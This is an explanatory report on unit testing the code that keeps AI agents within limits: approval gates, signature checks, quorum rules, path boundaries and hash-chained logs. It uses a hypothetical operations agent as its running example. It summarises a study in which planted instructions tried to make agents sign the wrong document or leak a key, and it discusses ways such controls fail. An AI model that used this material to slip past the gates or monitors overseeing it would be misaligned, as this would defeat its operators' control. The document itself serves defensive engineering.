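# Unit testing the safety checks in AI agents: signatures, quorums and boundaries

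## Which parts of an AI agent can be unit tested

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary program code carries them out. The model only reads and produces text, so it cannot restart a server or delete a file by itself. The surrounding code sends the model its input, reads the reply and runs whatever command the reply names. Engineers call this code the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model.

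A unit test automatically checks that one small piece of code gives the expected result for a chosen input. Unit tests work on a harness much as they do on any other program, but not in the same way on the model, because its reply to the same input can differ between runs. The code that determines whether a proposed action may take effect is usually in the harness, so some of the code that keeps an agent within its limits can be unit tested.

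*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) distinguishes the agent harness, which acts while the agent is working, from two older kinds of harness: software testing scripts that run code under controlled conditions, and machine learning programs that run a model through a set of tasks and score it. It defines an agent harness as having four parts: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what the model reads; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Code that blocks the deletion of customer data meets the last condition, but a prompt telling the model to leave the data alone does not.

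### One turn of an operations agent

A hypothetical operations agent handles outages for an online service. It may restart services and delete files under /srv/cache. It may also switch the service to its backup database, but only with signed approvals from two of the three on-call engineers. Each approval is valid for ten minutes. At 02:10 a monitoring system raises an alert that the main database is slow and a disk is almost full. One turn of the agent then runs like this.

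1. The harness gathers the alert, recent log lines and a list of available tools into one text.
2. It sends the text to the model. Suppose the reply names the tool "switch_database" and the target "backup".
3. The parser, a part of the harness, turns the reply into a record with a tool name and arguments, or reports an error if the reply does not fit the expected format.
4. The gate, the code that allows or rejects a requested action before the harness carries it out, compares the record with the rules and with the approvals on file.
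5. If the gate allows the action, the harness runs the tool. The result, or the reason for the rejection, goes into the text for the next turn.

Only step 2 uses the model, which generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by sampling from a probability distribution. The other steps can be deterministic, meaning that the same input and state always give the same result. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, write such a step as $s_{k+1} = f_k(s_k, x_k)$, where the state $s_k$ and the input $x_k$ together determine the next state. For the gate, the input is the parsed record, and the state includes the approvals on file and the time. An approval from 02:14 is valid at 02:20 but not at 02:30, so a gate that reads the system clock can give different results for the same record and approvals. Programmers avoid this by passing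 the time in as an input. Step 5 needs similar care, because the tool's code may be deterministic while the database it uses is not.

Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always takes the most probable next token, does not make step 2 repeatable in practice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on 500 programming tasks, ten times per configuration, for 60,000 runs in all. At temperature zero, one model, Qwen3-32B, solved an average of 22.3% of the tasks in one of the harnesses, but single passes ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. They list floating-point precision and the way servers batch requests among the causes. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small differences grew into different approaches to the task. An operations agent would probably also vary between runs, though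 the size of the spread may differ because the study tested open-weight models repairing code.

Some safety checks rely on a person or a model instead of ordinary code. In a comparison of coding tools, Mandl and colleagues note that a human, a rule, a hook (a script that runs at a set point) or a classifier model may check an action in Claude Code. When a second model gives the approval, the check itself becomes probabilistic, and they leave open when such a check can still be relied on. Unit tests in the usual sense apply to the rule and the hook.

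### Requests and commits

A request is an action the model proposes, and a commit is an action that takes effect. Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, bases a protocol on this distinction. Agents may compute from any information they hold, but a separate service checks each proposal against the current state before anything happens, and a refused proposal is never committed. The service has to use the current state because it can change while the model composes a request. If an engineer withdraws an approval at 02:15, a request the model began composing at 02:14 should fail. The check has to come before the action because a later correction can compensate for a deletion or a payment but cannot change the fact that it happened. Salas also counts sending data across a trust boundary as an effect. By that definition, an operations agent that pastes log lines into an outside search engine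 has committed an action, even though the tool only "reads".

A gate in front of the tools is one of several places to stop a bad action. *Cordon* (2026), which proposes database-style transactions for agents, sorts existing mechanisms into five stages, from defences before the model plans anything to repair and audit after the effect. Early mechanisms can prevent damage, while later ones have more information about what the agent did but may act too late. The operations agent's gate acts early, using only a request, the approvals and the rules.

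Published designs follow the same split. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that separates the model's proposals from execution authorised by the host program, but claims no formal safety guarantee for it. The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, defines hooks through which an agent platform can enforce safety policies at runtime. Microsoft's *agent control specification* includes a check before every tool call. The checking code must keep no memory between calls, return the same verdict for the same inputs, and deny the action if the runtime hits an error. The host supplies a complete snapshot each time. This design suits unit testing very well because a test can set everything the verdict depends on.

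### A test with a scripted model

The following Python test covers the case where the model requests a database switch and only one engineer has approved it.

```python
from ops_agent import run_turn
from test_helpers import signed_approval

class ScriptedModel:
    def reply(self, context):
        return '{"tool": "switch_database", "target": "backup"}'

class RecordingDatabase:
    def __init__(self):
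        self.switches = []
    def switch(self, target):
        self.switches.append(target)

def test_one_approval_does_not_switch_database():
    database = RecordingDatabase()
    approval = signed_approval("asha", "switch_database",
                               "backup", signed_at="02:14")

    result = run_turn(model=ScriptedModel(), database=database,
                      approvals=[approval], now="02:16")

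    assert result.reason == "quorum not met"
    assert database.switches == []
```

`ScriptedModel` is a mock, which is a scripted stand-in for a component. It has the same interface as the real model but always returns the one reply that the programmer wrote, so the test doesn't show what the real model would have sent. `RecordingDatabase` stands in for the real database and only keeps a list of the switches it receives. Each of the two `assert` lines makes the test fail unless its condition holds. The last one checks what the test is meant to establish, that no commit followed the model's request.

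Every test also needs an oracle, which is a way to determine the correct result. Here the oracle is the written rule requiring approval from two engineers, which the programmer has translated into assertions. This oracle takes little work to create because the rule is exact, but nobody has an equally exact rule for judging whether switching databases was a sensible response to the alert.

Asha's approval is deliberately valid in every respect. If it had expired, a gate could reject it for that reason and commit nothing, even if the code for counting approvers were missing. The test also checks the reason for the rejection, because nothing would be committed if the parser failed on the reply and no request reached the gate. A gate that rejected every switch with the same message would still pass, so a companion test should supply two approvals and assert that exactly one switch happens. Anthropic's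 *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise recommends testing models on both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services, describes how to test agents this way more generally. It combines three techniques from conventional software. A trace records what the agent did in one turn, with a separate entry for each significant operation, such as a call to the model or a tool. Mocked model replies put the agent in a chosen situation immediately and avoid the per-token price of a cloud model. Assertions then compare the trace with the expected behaviour, and a failed assertion stops the release.

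One of their two case studies is a cloud incident agent that closely resembles the invented one in this report. One of its tests checks that the agent consults the system's architecture before reading error logs, because similar errors occur across many services and the logs alone suggest wrong causes. Another test mocks the tools instead of the model. The tools return scripted evidence of a changed network rule, and the test checks whether the agent names that change as the cause.

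Kohl and colleagues state two limits. Their evaluation is qualitative, with no measured comparison between development with and without such tests. Their code also depends on one Amazon interface, although they expect a move to another to need changes only in the real and mocked model classes. The tests they describe for the two agents check whether the right tool ran or whether the agent found the right cause, but none checks that the harness refused an action. The techniques are easy enough to apply to refusals, as the database test shows, but the case studies are not evidence of how well they work for that purpose.

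### What each level of testing holds fixed

The database test runs the parser, the gate and the code that dispatches tools together, so by a strict definition it is a small integration test. A narrower unit test would leave out the model and give the gate a ready-made record. What a test holds fixed matters more than what it is called, because the test can't reveal faults in those parts.

| Level | Held fixed | What it can reveal |
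|---|---|---|
| Unit test | The input, the time, and stand-ins for everything outside one piece of code | A wrong result from that piece for that input |
| Integration test | The model's reply, and often the outside services | Pieces that work alone but disagree, such as a parser and a gate that use different names for the target |
| End-to-end test | The starting situation and the task | Faults in the assembled system, such as missing credentials |
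| Model evaluation | The tasks, the scoring and the harness | How often the model chooses well |

A single pass or fail means much less once the real model is running. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes statistical tests for agents, identifies two assumptions behind traditional testing that agents break: the same input gives the same output, and a test either passes or fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares the result to a flaky test, which can pass on one run and fail on the next though nobody has changed the system.

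Model evaluations therefore repeat each task and report a rate. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). The rate measures the harness and the model together. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) concludes that nobody can identify the cause of a change in measured performance without holding the harness fixed. If the team updates both and the operations agent then handles more outages well, the team cannot tell from the evaluation which update helped.

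Testers usually picture the levels of testing as a pyramid, with many quick unit tests at the bottom and a few slow tests of the whole system at the top. In the version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the upper layers provide higher confidence. For a rule like two approvals out of three, I expect unit tests to provide more. An end-to-end run doesn't test the gate if the model never requests a switch. Getting a real model to make a particular request takes repeated attempts, as Kohl and colleagues observe of agent behaviour in general, whereas a mock makes the request every time.

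### The safety-critical parts

A component is safety-critical if its failure lets a harmful action take effect. The gate is safety-critical, and so is the parser, because if it drops part of a file path, the gate may check one file while the tool deletes another. The code that lays out the incident summary is not safety-critical. The model is safety-critical only for some requests. A foolish request for a database switch does no harm as long as the gate works, but the gate allows restarts without approval, so a foolish restart request takes effect. The remaining requests must pass three checks in the harness before they take effect.

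Signature integrity concerns whether an approval is genuine and fits the action. Each engineer uses their own secret key to compute a signature, a short piece of data that accompanies the approval. The harness can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. The harness also has to compare the signed text with the request and the time, because Asha's approval of a switch to the backup database must not authorise a switch to a different database, or the same switch an hour later.

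A quorum is a set of approvers large enough to authorise an action. For the database switch, the rule requires any two of the three on-call engineers. The check must count distinct on-call engineers, so two approvals from Asha count once, and an approval from an engineer who is not on call does not count. Under this rule, one person's mistake or one stolen key cannot move the database, and the agent can still get its approvals when one engineer is asleep.

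Boundary enforcement keeps an action within limits set in advance, without asking anyone at the time. The operations agent may delete /srv/cache/thumbnails/old.jpg but not /srv/data/orders.db. The limit applies to the file that would actually be deleted, which is not always obvious from the path.

All three checks apply rules that people wrote with certain situations in mind. A novel incident is one that neither the agent's specification nor its tests anticipated. Suppose that during the outage the storage system also fails, and an engineer temporarily redirects customers' uploads to /srv/cache. When the disk fills up, the model requests the deletion of the oldest files there. The gate allows it because the files are in the permitted directory, and the harness deletes the only copies of those uploads, even though the parser, the gate and the tool have each done what their tests require.

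## Signature integrity: testing that an approval is authentic and fits the action

An approval is a few lines of data, and anyone who can send data to the harness could put Asha's name in it, so the gate checks her signature instead. The signing function takes her secret key $sk$ and a message $m$ and returns a signature. The verification function takes the message, the signature and the matching public key $pk$, which the harness stores, and returns accept or reject.

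A sound scheme has to be correct, which means that for every message

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m)) = \text{accept}$$

A signature scheme also has to be unforgeable, meaning that nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce an accepted signature for a message the key's holder never signed. A test can check correctness on an example by signing a message and verifying the result. Unforgeability covers every signature an attacker might try, but tests can only present known kinds of bad signature. Confidence that other forgeries will fail comes from the mathematics behind the scheme.

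HMAC, a common alternative, uses one shared key. The sender computes a short code from the key and the message, and the receiver recomputes the code and compares the two. Madden (2022), in *CVE-2022-21449*, advises designers to ask whether HMAC would be enough, because programmers are far less likely to get it wrong than a signature scheme. But anyone who can check an HMAC code can also create one, which is a serious drawback for approvals. If the harness held Asha's HMAC key, an intruder in the harness could forge her approvals. With her public key, the harness can verify her approvals but can't produce them. HMAC is a better fit where the same program writes a message and later checks it.

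### From a genuine signature to a usable approval

A valid signature shows that the bytes have not changed since the holder of the matching secret key signed them. Before using the approval, the gate must also check three things. The key must belong to someone who is currently allowed to approve a database switch. The signed text must cover the exact action, target, version and time limit, so that the signature applies only to this action. The approval must be fresh and unused. In a separate check, the gate counts how many engineers have approved, using only approvals that pass all of these tests.

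For the operations agent, the text that Asha signs could look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "appr-118",
  "signer": "asha",
  "action": "switch_database",
  "target": "backup",
  "config_version": 41,
  "signed_at": "2026-10-07T02:14:00Z"
}
```

The approval includes the configuration version because "backup" is only a name. If a colleague points that name at a different server at 02:15, Asha's approval no longer matches the switch that would take place, and the gate should reject it. The timestamp includes the date because an approval stamped only "02:14" would become valid again the next night. The ID lets the harness record that it has used the approval. A field outside the signed text gives no protection, since anyone handling the approval on its way to the gate could change that field.

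Different code checks each of the four facts, so one check can fail while the others work. Vulners' *CVE-2026-43983* reports that versions of Pocket ID, a login server, before 2.6.0 verified the integrity of a refresh token (a credential that a program exchanges for a new login token) but did not check again whether the user was still authorised. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65616* (2026) records that JFrog Artifactory, a server for software packages, validated refresh-token signatures incorrectly, which let ordinary users obtain an administrator token. CIRCL's *Improper Verification of Cryptographic Signature* lists 1,262 vulnerabilities in which a product fails to verify a signature or verifies it incorrectly.

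### One byte form for structured data

A signature covers bytes, but an approval is structured data that programs can write as bytes in many ways. JSON, used in the example above, allows fields in any order with any amount of space between them. Suppose Asha's laptop signs the text with "action" first, and a message queue then parses it and rewrites it with "target" first. The approval means the same thing, but the signature no longer matches.

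One solution is to sign the original text and send it unchanged, wrapped in an encoding that no program along the way will rearrange. The other is to agree on a canonical form, so that both sides convert the data to the same bytes before signing or verifying. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785), by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines such a form. It is an informational document, not an internet standard, but it has several open-source implementations.

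The scheme removes spaces between elements, sorts the fields of every object by name, writes strings and numbers in one fixed way, and encodes the result in UTF-8. It keeps the order of lists, which can carry meaning. It also forbids two fields with the same name in one object. Without that rule, the gate's parser and the tool's parser could resolve a duplicate "target" differently, and the gate might check one database while the tool switches to the other.

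The scheme also represents numbers as double-precision values, which cannot hold every large integer exactly. The integers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 both become the first of the two, so an approval for an incident with one of these numbers could also verify for the other. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing long integers as strings, and a test with those two values shows whether a harness does so.

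One example in the document's test data lists seven field names, including an emoji and a Hebrew letter, and gives their correct order. The emoji comes before the Hebrew letter because the scheme compares UTF-16 code units, the 16-bit numbers that JavaScript uses for text. Python's ordinary sort compares whole characters and puts the two in the opposite order. A Python canonicaliser that used this sort would fail the test, but tests with only plain English field names wouldn't reveal the error.

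### Tests for the database-switch approval

Each test below presents one approval to the gate at 02:16, unless the row gives another time. The approval is valid except for the one flaw listed in its row.

| Approval presented | Expected result | Defect the test catches |
|---|---|---|
| Asha's approval of this switch | Accepted | A gate that rejects everything |
| The same approval with one bit of the signed text changed | Rejected: bad signature | Code that skips verification or ignores its result |
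| A correct signature from an unknown key, or from one the team has revoked | Rejected: signer not authorised | Trust in whatever key arrives with the approval, or an outdated key list |
| A correctly signed approval for the target "reporting" | Rejected: wrong target | No comparison between the signed text and the request |
| Asha's approval at 02:24:01, one second after it expired | Rejected: expired | A missing time check, a wrong time zone or a wrong comparison sign |
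| An approval that has already authorised a switch | Rejected: already used | No record of used approvals |
| An empty signature, and one made up of zeros | Rejected: bad signature | A missing length or range check, or code that treats "no signature" as "nothing to verify" |
| An approval that names a signature algorithm other than the configured one | Rejected: algorithm not allowed | A sender who can choose how the harness checks the message |
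| The original fields in a different order, with the original signature | Accepted | Verification of the raw text in place of the canonical form |

Many message formats have a field that names the signature algorithm, and a verifier that relies on this field lets the sender pick a weak one. A list of allowed algorithms helps only if the code applies it properly. A May 2026 record in CIRCL's list describes a way to bypass the allowed algorithms in PyJWT, a widely used Python library for signed tokens. In its work on Sigstore, a system for signing software, the security company Trail of Bits favours setting the permitted algorithms in configuration, outside the message.

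Two of the rows look like this in Python:

```python
from ops_agent import check_approval
from test_helpers import TEST_KEYS, approval_fields, at, sign_as

REQUEST = {"action": "switch_database", "target": "backup",
           "config_version": 41}

def check(fields, signature, now="02:16:00"):
    return check_approval(fields, signature, REQUEST, keys=TEST_KEYS,
                          now=at(now), used_ids=set())

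def test_approval_for_another_target():
    fields = approval_fields(target="reporting")
    result = check(fields, sign_as("asha", fields))
    assert result.reason == "wrong target"

def test_approval_expires_after_ten_minutes():
    fields = approval_fields(signed_at=at("02:14:00"))
    signature = sign_as("asha", fields)
    assert check(fields, signature, now="02:24:00").accepted
    assert check(fields, signature, now="02:24:01").reason == "expired"
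```

The first test sets the target to "reporting" before signing the approval, because editing a signed approval would make the gate reject it for a broken signature rather than for the wrong target. The second test sets the time through `now`, so it doesn't have to wait ten minutes. It also establishes that an approval still counts at exactly 02:24:00, which the phrase "valid for ten minutes" leaves unclear. A further test should cover an approval dated in the future, because an engineer's laptop with a fast clock could otherwise extend the time limit.

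Replay needs two tests. A unit test can give the gate a set of used IDs that already contains "appr-118" and expect a rejection. That test would pass even if the harness never added anything to the set, so a second test has to run two turns with the same approval and check that only one switch happens. If two requests can run at the same time, the harness also has to mark the approval as used before it starts the switch. Otherwise both requests could pass the check before either was recorded. The record must survive a restart of the harness, but the harness can drop an ID once the approval has expired.

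The helper `sign_as` uses key pairs that the programmer generated once and stored with the tests. These fixed keys make signature tests repeatable, just as a fixed clock does for expiry tests. The keys must never appear in the live system's list of engineers, because anyone who can read the tests can sign with them. A short test of the live configuration can check that they are absent.

Fixed keys also let the tests store a complete example: an approval, its canonical bytes and a signature computed by a different program. Without such an example, the tests may both sign and verify with the harness's own canonicaliser. If that code left out the target field, it would do so in both steps, and the signatures would still match.

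### Apple's duplicated line

In February 2014 Apple fixed a flaw in the code that its devices used to set up encrypted connections. During the set-up a server signs part of the exchange to prove its identity, and the device verifies the signature. Apple's function did this in several steps. If a step failed, the instruction `goto fail` jumped to the end of the function, which released memory and returned the error code. In one place the instruction appeared twice:

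```c
if ((err = SSLHashSHA1.update(&hashCtx, &signedParams)) != 0)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
```

A C compiler ignores indentation, so the `if` applies only to the first `goto fail`, and the second runs every time. If the previous step succeeded, the error code was still zero, which means success, so the function reported success without checking the signature. The flaw (CVE-2014-1266) had been in Apple's phone software since September 2012. Bland estimates in *Finding More Than One Worm in the Apple* that it left hundreds of millions of devices vulnerable for 17 months. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited it.

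Bland, a former Google engineer, argues that a unit test would have caught the fault. He found the same sequence of steps six times in one file, moved it into its own function, and replaced the hash functions with stand-ins that he could make fail. He then wrote a small test that made each step fail in turn and checked that the function reported the failure. When he put the duplicated line back, the function reported success where the test for the last step required a failure. The work took him a couple of hours, and he had never seen the code before.

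Adam Langley, a cryptography engineer, thought a test would be difficult because the fault lay so deep in the exchange that a tester would need a second implementation of the whole protocol to send invalid messages. Arie van Deursen, a professor of software engineering, noted that long functions with many branches are hard to test as they stand. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, observed that nobody can test every combination of inputs. Bland replies that these are obstacles to testing the whole system or the existing code, and that programmers can restructure code to make one step testable.

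Bland already knew where the fault was, so his couple of hours do not show how long an engineer would have needed to find it. But his test follows a rule that requires no hindsight, which is to make every step fail and check that the caller receives an error. He accepts that other measures, such as code review and compiler warnings about unreachable code, might also have caught the fault. His wider claim, that Apple's engineering culture was to blame, is less well supported. His evidence for it is the repeated code and a newspaper's quotations from an anonymous former employee.

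The same class of defect still occurs. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a 2026 record for bc-csharp, a C# cryptography library. Before version 2.7.0, the library validated one kind of certificate by checking its validity period, revocation status and chain of issuers, but not the signature on the certificate itself. The second row of the table, in which a single bit is changed, tests for this omission.

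### Java's missing range check

The defect in Java was of a different kind, because the code did carry out the verification and still got the wrong answer. ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, produces signatures made up of two numbers, $r$ and $s$. Both must lie between 1 and $n-1$, where $n$ is a large prime number that belongs to the chosen curve. The verifier takes a number $z$ derived from the message's hash, the public key $Q$ and a fixed point $G$ on the curve, and computes

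$$P = (z s^{-1})\,G + (r s^{-1})\,Q$$

The verifier accepts the signature if the first coordinate of $P$ equals $r$ modulo $n$. If $r$ and $s$ are both zero, the message and the key no longer affect the result, and the comparison becomes $0 = 0$. The algorithm therefore first rejects values outside the allowed range, which excludes zero. Java omitted this check, so it accepted an all-zero signature for any message and any public key.

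Java computed the inverse $s^{-1}$ as $s^{n-2}$, a standard shortcut that gives the right result for every nonzero value but returns zero when $s$ is zero. Zero has no inverse, so a division-by-zero error might otherwise have exposed the mistake. Java also omitted a later step in the algorithm that would have caught the bad signature by rejecting a special result called the point at infinity.

The fault arrived in Java 15, when developers rewrote the older C++ code in Java and left out its range check. Madden, who worked at the security company ForgeRock, reported the flaw (CVE-2022-21449) in November 2021, and Oracle released a fix in April 2022. Madden judged that neither the C++ nor the Java version had very good test coverage, and that even a quick reading of the specification would suggest testing invalid values of $r$ and $s$. Oracle rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity, while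 ForgeRock rated it 10 because so many login systems depend on these signatures.

A test for the all-zero signature alone would be too narrow. Feisty Duck's *Two zeros bypass Java's ECDSA signature check* notes that other invalid values also passed. Connect2id, the company behind a popular Java library for signed tokens, apologised in *CVE-2022-21449* (2022) for its first assessment, because the library had not blocked every invalid value on the affected versions of Java. Tests of a range check should therefore try both ends of the range, with each of the signature's two numbers out of range separately as well as together.

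### Published test vectors

Many programmers test signatures with a round trip, in which the test signs a message, verifies it and expects success. Code with either of the historical defects passes this test. Apple's function accepted good signatures as well as bad ones. Java's signing function never produces a zero, so a round trip never supplies the value that the missing check should have rejected. A test that changes one bit of a genuine message or signature would reveal Apple's defect but almost certainly not Java's, because both numbers in the signature would still be in range. To catch Java's defect, a programmer has to know that zero is dangerous and write a test that uses it.

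Project Wycheproof collects that knowledge in a suite of cryptographic tests. Bleichenbacher and Duong (2016) announced it at Google in *Project Wycheproof*, with more than 80 test cases that had already uncovered over 40 security bugs. Schneier (2016), in *Google Releases Crypto Test Suite*, quotes Google's reasoning that software engineers prevent bugs with unit tests and that many cryptographic problems can be solved the same way. Volunteers now maintain the project as data files that work with any programming language.

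Each entry in these files is a test vector, a fixed input with its expected result. An ECDSA vector holds a message, a signature and one of three verdicts, which a Trail of Bits guide for developers explains. A library should accept a "valid" signature and reject an "invalid" one. It may accept or reject an "acceptable" one, which is permissible but has an undesirable feature. A test loads the file, passes each entry to the verification function and compares the result with the verdict.

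After finding the Java defect, Madden ran the vectors against Java 17, and they exposed it immediately. Eckenfels (2022) concluded in *CVE-2022-21449*, a message to the Java developers' mailing list, that Java's own tests should probably include the vectors.

Trail of Bits' *We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof* (2025) reports that an intern ran the vectors on elliptic, a JavaScript library with more than 10 million downloads a week, and found five vulnerabilities. Three were minor parsing faults. One was another missing range check, this time in the code for the EdDSA algorithm, and it allowed someone who had seen a valid signature to produce a second, different one for the same message. If the operations agent recognised used approvals by their signatures, it would treat the second signature as a new approval. It should instead record the ID contained in the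 signed text.

The last of the five made the library reject valid signatures. The code measured the length of a message's hash after converting it to a number, and the conversion dropped any zeros at the front. The error appears only when the hash begins with enough zeros, which happens about once in $2^{32}$ (roughly four billion) messages. Randomly generated messages would almost never trigger it, but a stored test vector does so on every run. The maintainers fixed the range check within days, but they still hadn't fixed this error when Trail of Bits published its account in November 2025, more than a year after the error was reported.

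Project Wycheproof no longer tests other people's libraries, because that only finds faults after a project has committed them. It asks each project to run its test vectors on every change. Google's BoringSSL does something similar, and BoringSSL's *Update Wycheproof test vectors* records that its developers have contributed their own ECDSA vectors. A team building an agent should run the Wycheproof vectors through the function its gate calls, since a wrapper around a sound library can add faults. The vectors contain nothing about databases or on-call engineers, so a harness could pass them all and still accept an approval for the wrong target.

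### Hash-chained action logs

The harness also keeps a log of requests, approvals and commits, which the team needs when it investigates an outage. A hash chain makes changes to such a log detectable. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short value, and finding two texts with the same value is infeasible. Each log entry $e_i$ is stored with a hash that also covers the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

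The bars mean one text follows the other. If someone edits entry 3 of a five-entry log, the stored $h_3$ no longer matches. Replacing $h_3$ as well breaks the match at entry 4. Unit tests can edit an entry, delete one from the middle, or swap two. In each case, the checker should report the first position that fails.

Two changes leave the chain consistent. Someone can remove the last entries, because the remaining ones still match each other. And someone with permission to write the whole log can change an early entry and compute all the later hashes again, since the function needs no secret. To detect either, the checker needs an anchor, which is a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries, stored where the harness and its administrators cannot change it. A test can record both the limit and the remedy:

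```python
def test_truncated_log_needs_an_anchor():
    log = make_log(entries=5)
    anchor = (5, log[-1].hash)

    assert chain_is_consistent(log[:3])
    assert not matches_anchor(log[:3], anchor)
```

The first assertion expects a damaged log to pass. It documents what the chain can't detect, so that nobody later relies on the chain alone. Entries written after the latest anchor are unprotected until the next one. How often the harness should send an anchor therefore depends on how much of the log the team can tolerate losing. Signed approvals are somewhat safer than the other entries, because an intruder could delete Asha's approval but couldn't forge one without her key.

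### Signing keys in hardware

The operations agent receives signatures from people, but other agents sign things themselves, such as code changes or documents, with keys that belong to the people they work for. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, August 2026), from Huawei's security laboratory in Helsinki, describes a design that keeps the key in a separate device. The device returns signatures but never releases the key, so the agent has no key file to leak. However, it signs any request that arrives through a valid session, even one that comes from instructions hidden in a document the agent has read.

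Their design therefore places four layers of checks in front of the device, which is itself the fifth layer. The first registers the agent and the keystore with each other. The second opens a session with a one-time key and issues a token that carries the agent's identity, its permitted tools, an expiry time, a limit on the number of signatures and the user's exact request. An HMAC protects each later call. The third applies fixed rules, the most important of which compares hashes. The operator registers the hash of the document to sign before the agent reads anything from outside, and this layer rejects any other document. The fourth uses a language model to judge whether the request fits what the user asked for. If the operator registered no hash, a person has to approve the signature.

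The hash comparison binds the signature to an exact document, as the approval in the running example binds Asha's signature to an exact switch. This requires the operator to know the document in advance, which is impossible when the agent's task is to write it.

Sambrook and Sovio tested the design with planted instructions that told the agent to sign the wrong document or reveal the key. Across three models, the attacks succeeded in 18.1% of 144 trials without the protective layers and in none of 144 with them. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with protection was 2.6%. The trials without protection show that the threat is real and that a hardware key alone does not stop an agent from signing the wrong document. The zero is less informative than it looks, because the protected system had no key file for an attack to find, and the result for substituted documents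 follows from the hash comparison, as Sambrook and Sovio note. A few unit tests could establish that second result.

They also tested the session layer directly, without a model, using four kinds of probe: reusing a one-time key, altering one byte of a token, overwriting the user's recorded request and exceeding the signature limit. Each probe ran 20 times, and all 80 attempts failed. The first two closely resemble the replay and changed-bit rows in the table. With the protection on, the agents attempted a harmless task in ten runs and completed it every time.

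The attack trials used a program that imitates the hardware, although the integration tests also passed on a real security chip. The judging model did not reliably notice when a document had been substituted, and Sambrook and Sovio conclude that no guarantee should depend on it. The prototype's log has no hash chain or signed entries, which they recommend adding for real use.

Load tests on the real chip showed a problem that tests with a fixed clock would miss. With 20 agents signing at once, 67 of 100 calls failed, because the chip was so slow that sessions passed their five-minute expiry or ran out of quota before the agents had finished. The system failed closed, so it produced no unauthorised signatures. An operations team could have the same problem if its approvals spent most of their ten minutes in a queue, and it would need to load-test the whole system to find out.

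### True claims, informed signers and stolen keys

A valid signature does not guarantee that the approver had accurate information. Suppose the model misreads the 02:10 alert and reports that the main database has lost its disk, when the database is only slow. Asha signs an approval based on that report. Every check in the table passes, and the harness switches databases unnecessarily. Adding the report to the signed text would let the team prove later what Asha had seen, but it would not make the report correct.

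The signature also does not show that Asha understood what she signed. At two in the morning, after a dozen similar requests, she may approve without reading. Sambrook and Sovio describe this approval fatigue as a weakness of any design that falls back on a person, and their prototype does not limit how many requests reach the operator. A team can reduce the problem by asking for fewer approvals and showing the action and target plainly on the approval screen. Unit tests can check that the screen displays the same target that Asha signs, but not that she reads it.

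If a thief copies an engineer's secret key, no verification function can distinguish the thief's signatures from the engineer's. The gate can reject the thief's signatures only after somebody notices the theft and revokes the key. If the thief copies the key at midnight and the engineer reports the theft at 03:00, the gate will accept the thief's approvals for three hours, including all of the 02:10 outage.

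## Quorum arithmetic: testing that enough distinct approvers agreed

Once the gate has verified each signature, it checks whether enough engineers have approved. The simplest rule, k-of-n, requires approval from at least $k$ distinct members of a group of $n$. The database switch uses two of three. Under a simple majority, $k$ is the smallest whole number greater than $n/2$, which is three in a group of four or five.

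A Byzantine quorum is larger because the rule has to hold even if some members have Byzantine faults. Such members may behave in any way, including telling different parties different things. If a thief copies an engineer's key, that engineer counts as one of these members.

In code, each of these rules is a single comparison between a count and a threshold. Programmers may count the wrong things, or they may calculate a threshold that is right only for some group sizes.

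### Why two quorums must overlap

Suppose the operations agent runs in two data centres, and the link between them fails during the outage. Each copy of the harness collects approvals separately. One copy might gather enough to switch to the backup database while the other gathers enough to stay on the main one, and customers' orders would go into both databases. The quorum rule prevents this if any two quorums share a member who will approve at most one of the two plans.

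Let each quorum have $q$ members. Two quorums $A$ and $B$ have $2q$ places between them, but the group has only $n$ people to fill those places, so at least $2q - n$ people must belong to both:

$$|A \cap B| = |A| + |B| - |A \cup B| \ge 2q - n$$

For two of three, the overlap is at least $2 \times 2 - 3 = 1$. That is enough while every engineer is honest. If up to $f$ members may be faulty, they could be the very people in the overlap, and they could approve both plans. For safety, the overlap therefore has to be larger than $f$:

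$$2q - n > f$$

Raising $q$ makes this easier to satisfy, but it also makes the group easier to block. Faulty members may never answer, so the other $n - f$ must be able to form a quorum without them:

$$q \le n - f$$

Both conditions can hold only if $n > 3f$. A group needs at least four people to tolerate one faulty member, and a group of four has a quorum of three.

Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, gave the two conditions in a more general form. For every set of members that could fail together, any two quorums must share a member outside that set, and some quorum must contain no one from it. For up to $f$ faults, they use quorums of $(n+f+1)/2$ members, rounded up. This formula assumes signed data, which a faulty member can withhold but cannot alter unnoticed. Without signatures, any two quorums must share at least $2f+1$ members, and the group needs more than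 $4f$ members. Signatures reduce the smallest group that can tolerate one fault from five members to four.

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, derive the same minimum differently. Their algorithm keeps several copies of a service, called replicas, in agreement. It must be able to proceed after $n - f$ replies, because $f$ replicas may be faulty and never reply. But the replicas that haven't replied may only be slow, in which case $f$ of the replies received could come from faulty ones. The honest replies must still outnumber the faulty ones, so $n - 2f > f$, which gives $n > 3f$.

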